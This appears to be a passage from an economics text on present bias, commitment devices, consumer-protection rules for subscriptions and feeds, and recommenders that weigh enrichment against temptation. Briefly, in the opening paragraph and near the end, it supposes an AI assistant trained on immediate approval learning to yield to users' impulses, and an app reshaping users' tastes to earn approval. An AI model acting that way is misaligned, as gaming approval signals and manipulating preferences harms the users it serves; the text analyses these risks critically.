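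An AI assistant could combine a firm limit with reasonable exceptions, much as the bank's rules allowed a saver with a hospital bill to withdraw her locked money. A user might tell it in the morning to block videos after 11 p.m., and agree that any later change will take effect the next day. If she asked it at midnight to lift the block, a refusal would annoy her. An assistant trained on users' immediate approval may therefore learn to give in, or to accept weak excuses as emergencies. Asking users the next morning to rate the previous evening, and training the assistant on those ratings, would weaken that incentive. A company that charges a flat fee for the assistant has little to gain from her watching more videos. But if she wants to limit her use of the assistant itself and the company earns money from advertising, it has the same conflict of interest as the video app.

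A naive person may still end up with a good device without recognizing her own weakness. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people can choose an organization because its members have done well in the past, even if they don't understand that its restrictions are the reason. For example, someone might join a strict study group because its members pass their exams. To choose an app limit or an assistant this way, a naive person would need to know how its users fare after several months, which she can't learn from download counts or first-day ratings.

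## Protections that do not depend on the user's foresight

A naive person has little reason to look for a commitment device, so a protection can reach her only if it applies without her asking for it. It will then also apply to satisfied customers and to people who predict their own preferences well. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) propose a test, which they call asymmetric paternalism, for such rules. A rule passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to everyone else.

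### Weighing the two groups

Suppose a share p of people make the mistake. A rule gains each of them B and costs each of the others C. Running it costs I per person and changes firms' profits by ΔΠ per person. The rule is worth having if

pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

In the earlier credit example, lenders break even, so ΔΠ is 0. Letting borrowers defer payment without interest left a fully naive borrower 39 better off and a sophisticated one 10 worse off. If we ignore running costs, that rule passes when more than about 20% of borrowers are naive. Charging a single suitable interest rate on all deferrals left the sophisticated borrower no worse off, so it passes however few borrowers are naive.

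The formula gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. The gym with no competitors gained exactly what its naive member lost, so a rule that only stopped this transfer would have zero value under the formula. A regulator who objects to exploitation itself would have to give less weight to profits that come from customers' wrong forecasts.

Critics usually object that such rules override adults' choices, and that governments may choose no better. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) cites the economist Edward Glaeser's argument that lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else but less incentive to decide well. One reply is that lawmakers decide in advance and for other people, and Fedyk's participants could foresee other people's present bias even though they missed their own. But experts can also overestimate how naive people are, as they did in the payday loan study. Rules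 with a very low C are safest, because they do little harm if the regulator has overestimated p.

### Cancellation, reminders and cooling-off periods

Easy cancellation does well on this test. The naive subscriber in the earlier example, with β = 1/2, paid 10 a month for a year because she kept postponing a tedious phone call. If cancelling took an effort below 10, she would cancel at once. With a button that takes an effort of 1, she would be better off by 119. A sophisticated subscriber also saves effort, although she may lose the free month if the firm can no longer fund it with fees from people who delay cancelling.

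Some adults may want a contract that is hard to leave, for instance to stop themselves from quitting the gym. The law can allow this by letting them explicitly choose a fixed term. Easy cancellation would be the default, and people who like a service could keep it.

A cancel button does not help a subscriber who never thinks about cancelling, so she also needs a reminder. If reminders cut an inert newspaper reader's monthly chance of failing to cancel from 85% to 50%, the average cost of a trial she did not want to continue would fall from about €175 to about €24. The reminders would take a few seconds of a satisfied reader's time.

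Card networks already require some reminders. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), Visa has required merchants since 2020 to send a cancellation link at least seven days before a trial becomes a paid subscription. Mastercard sets a window of three to seven days and also requires cancellation instructions with every later receipt.

A reminder sent a week before the deadline can fail because the subscriber can still put off cancelling without being charged. She compares an effort of 1 today with the same effort tomorrow, which she counts as 0.5, so she waits. She would cancel on the last day, when waiting would lead to a charge of 10, but by then she may have forgotten. A second reminder on that day would help her more than a longer notice period.

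Ending every trial unless the customer renews would protect her even if she ignored all reminders. But people who want to continue would then have to act, and some will put off renewing. This rule therefore has a higher C than a reminder, especially for a service that most trial users want to keep.

Cooling-off periods help with a different mistake, projection bias. The customer who signed up for the gym while rested will cancel on a tired evening if she can still get her money back. But a buyer with naive present bias still expects to exercise a week later, because the visits are still in the future, so she keeps the contract. EU law gives people fourteen days to withdraw from most online purchases. If that period starts at signing, it ends before a free month does, so the buyer can't learn from her first bill in time to withdraw. A refund right inconveniences a confident buyer little if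 she can start using the product immediately, and less than a compulsory waiting period would.

### The law on subscriptions

American regulators call a contract term a "negative option" if it lets the seller treat a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has tried to regulate these terms more strictly, but the broad rule it adopted in 2024 is not in force.

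| Measure | Main requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule of 1973 | Disclosures and a chance to refuse, for product-of-the-month plans | In force |
| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), 2010 | Clear terms, express consent and a simple way to stop charges, for online sales | In force |
| FTC "click-to-cancel" rule, 2024 | Cancelling at least as easy as signing up, in all media | Struck down in July 2025 |
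| Possible new FTC rule | Not yet settled | Public comments closed in April 2026 |
| New York City rule | Cancelling as easy as signing up | Effective October 1, 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | New duties on subscriptions, manipulative design and addictive features | Proposed on November 11, 2026 |

The 1973 rule covers very little of the market. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), which asks for comments on a new rule, puts the number of sellers subject to the old one at 25. The 2024 rule would have covered every kind of negative option. A federal appeals court struck it down solely because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025) reports that the judges said they "certainly do not endorse"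 unfair or deceptive subscription practices.

The FTC began a new rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule in March 2026. After reviewing the comments, it can propose a rule or take no further action (Covington, *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026). It does not appear to have proposed one since. Meanwhile, it enforces ROSCA case by case. In October 2026, the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer, partly for failing to explain adequately how to cancel automatic refills (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, a law firm newsletter, October 13, 2026). Some states and cities go further than federal law. New York City's rule, for example, resembles the federal one that the court struck down (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

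In Europe, the broad rules are still a proposal. The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the Digital Fairness Act on November 11. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new duties. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so the existing directives still apply.

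Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal would blacklist several "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. It would also require an off switch for addictive features and an easy way to cancel subscriptions. Easy cancellation helps anyone who notices an unwanted charge, but the off switch helps only a user who thinks she needs it. A naive user leaves the addictive feature on because she expects to stop after one more video, so the feature would have to be off by default to protect her.

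Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly argues that the proposal still leaves too much to users. She cites the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including wasted time. That is about €30 for each EU resident. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the ideas but doubt that the text is clear and coherent enough to protect people effectively.

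### Rules for feeds and chatbots

Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, a companion chatbot operator that knows a user is a minor must remind her at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that she should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminders are on by default, so she does not have to foresee a problem. But the adults in the screen-time experiment averaged less than three hours per day on all the listed apps together, so such a reminder would rarely have reached the average participant. It would also miss a teenager who becomes attached through many short conversations.

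A frequent prompt could do much more, if it made people reconsider. Suppose one appears after every ten videos in the earlier model of an app, and always gives the user's planning self a chance to stop. The naive visitor who lost 4 per visit (p = 0.9) would then watch about four unwanted videos instead of nine, and end up about 0.9 better off than if she had stayed away. Even if the platform made its content impossible to resist between prompts, she would lose only about 1.2. This protection doesn't depend on her forecast, and a satisfied viewer loses only the second it takes to continue.

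Real prompts are weaker because people dismiss them without thinking. HabitLab's easy measures shortened Facebook visits only slightly. A platform that still earns money from every extra minute of use also has a reason to make its prompts easy to ignore.

The break reminder in SB 243 is only a warning, and it leaves the operator's incentive unchanged. An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

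Another California law, SB 976 of 2024, bars platforms from showing minors a feed that selects items using data about them unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block that part of the law while a challenge continued. The restriction makes it harder for a platform to find what keeps a particular child watching, but the platform still earns more when the child stays. Legal liability, as in the March 2026 decision against Meta and Google, addresses that incentive more directly because damages make excessive use expensive for the company.

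Both California laws apply these limits to minors, so the objection about overriding adults' choices has little force. For adults, a prompt that anyone can dismiss is easier to defend than a ban on personalized feeds, which would take away something many users value.

### Recommending what people will be glad they watched

A different approach is to change what the recommender is trying to achieve. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Its enrichment, u, is the lasting value she gets from it, and its temptation, v, is how strongly it appeals to her when she chooses. She picks the option with the highest score

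λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight she puts on enrichment. One of her options is always something off the platform, such as another app, work or sleep.

Suppose λ = 0.25, and the platform can recommend a documentary (u = 10, v = 2), a popular science show (u = 6, v = 7) or a cat video (u = 2, v = 10). On some evenings the user's alternative is scrolling through another app, which has an enrichment of 1 and a score of 6.25. On others it is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 12 and a score of 5.25.

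| Recommended item | Its score | Enrichment if she could scroll instead | Enrichment if she could revise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4 | 1 (she scrolls) | 12 (she revises) |
| Science show | 6.75 | 6 (she watches) | 6 (she watches) |
| Cat video | 8 | 2 (she watches) | 2 (she watches) |

Recommending the documentary, the worthiest item, fails when she could be scrolling instead, because she ignores it and gets only 1. Even the cat video would be better for her. One of the authors once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

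Adding the science show to a list that already includes the cat video doesn't help either, because she will pick the cat video. When she should be revising, the best recommendation is one she will turn down, or none at all.

Anwar and colleagues therefore try to maximize the enrichment of what she actually consumes, on or off the platform. For each item, they calculate

P(she chooses it) × its enrichment + P(she does not) × the average enrichment of her alternatives

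and recommend the item with the highest total. In the example, the platform should recommend the documentary if it thinks the chance that she would otherwise be scrolling is below 55%, and the science show if the chance is higher. Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the best item one round at a time is also best over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except which alternative she has at the moment. Their model assumes that her tastes stay the same and that she never watches an item twice.

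A platform can't observe enrichment or temptation directly, but it can compare ratings with choices. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. Suppose the weight is 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices. The documentary then has a rating score of 8 and a choice score of 4, and the cat video has the reverse. With these weights,

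u = (3 × rating score − choice score)/2

This recovers an enrichment of 10 for the documentary and 2 for the cat video. A platform that treated ratings as a pure measure of value would value the cat video at 4. In practice the weights are also unknown, so the method estimates the weights and values together by finding those that best fit everyone's past ratings and choices. It also needs a survey to measure how worthwhile people's alternatives are on average.

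Skalse and Abate found that choices alone were insufficient evidence. Ratings add a second source, but the answer still depends on assumptions about how people rate.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside alternatives. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each system chose what to recommend for 50 rounds. Their method produced more enrichment than recommending by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks, both when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives and when they were more tempting. In the first case, recommending by clicks or temptation also beat recommending by enrichment or ratings, because it kept users away from less enriching alternatives.

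They then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It does not record which recommendations people saw, so they reconstructed plausible ones from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. They fitted their model to this data, treated the fitted values as true, and simulated 50 more choices per user. Their method again performed best, but no real person received its recommendations. Because their own model generated the simulated choices, the test shows only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

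The method also suits films better than social media feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing. Because it treats tastes as fixed, it does not account for recommendations that create habits.

Anwar and colleagues respond to the objection that their recommender overrides adults' choices. They argue that any recommender must serve either what the user values or what tempts her, and that theirs imposes no outside moral standard. They suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and an engagement-based one, and expect that users would always choose theirs. That seems right for a sophisticated user but not for a naive one. A naive user who thinks she will choose purely by enrichment expects to pick the documentary from a list of all three items, for a value of 10. A system that shows her only the science show looks worse to her, with a value of 6.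 She would therefore choose the longer list, watch the cat video and get 2. To protect her, the system has to be the default, with a search box for people who want something else.

### Changing what the provider is paid for

A platform that earns money from viewing time would lose revenue whenever such a recommender sent people back to their revision. Suppose the app from the earlier model can offer either a plain feed, which gives the user five videos and a gain of 5, or a moreish one, which gives her 14 videos and a loss of 4. The table shows what the app earns per visit, before costs, under different kinds of payment.

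| Payment | Plain feed | Moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers pay 0.10 per video | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| User pays a flat 60 a month | No extra | No extra |
| User pays a fifth of what she says the next morning the visit was worth | 1.00 | 0 |

Payment per use rewards feeds that are hard to stop using, and naive users are the ones who keep coming back. With an investment good such as exercise, by contrast, a gym that charges for each visit can't profit from visits that members expect to make but never make, but the charge may discourage them from going. A law requiring competing gyms to charge the full cost of each visit would therefore deprive even naive members of the benefit of a flat fee with free visits.

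The flat fee removes the reward for extra viewing. But a subscriber, like the light user of the AI assistant, may pay for visits she never makes and then forget to cancel.

Payment by later approval looks the most promising, because the user only has to report how the evening went, not forecast it. However, she may approve before the harm appears. If a month of pleasant evenings is worth 150 to her but leaves her with a habit that costs her 200 over the next year, the app still collects its payment of 30.

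The app could also change what she approves of. If it altered her tastes so that she enjoyed all 14 videos, she would report a gain of 14 and pay 2.80, even though she lost 4 by her original tastes. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems should influence people's preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection and that are not manipulative. Endorsement alone can't protect her, just as it couldn't protect Bob, who would endorse his conspiracy theories once he believed them. Requiring the change to be acceptable by her original tastes as well would come close to requiring unambiguous desirability, and would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana off the couch.

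The arrangement also needs a rule for users who never answer. If silence counts as approval, a user may keep putting off her objection, and the arrangement becomes another automatic renewal. But the app earns nothing from satisfied users who don't reply if silence counts as disapproval. Users who do reply can save money by understating how much they enjoyed themselves. An intermediary could avoid this by charging everyone a flat fee and dividing the money among apps according to the next morning's ratings, so users would not save money by giving low ratings. A naive user could still lose by paying the fee for evenings when she uses none of the apps.
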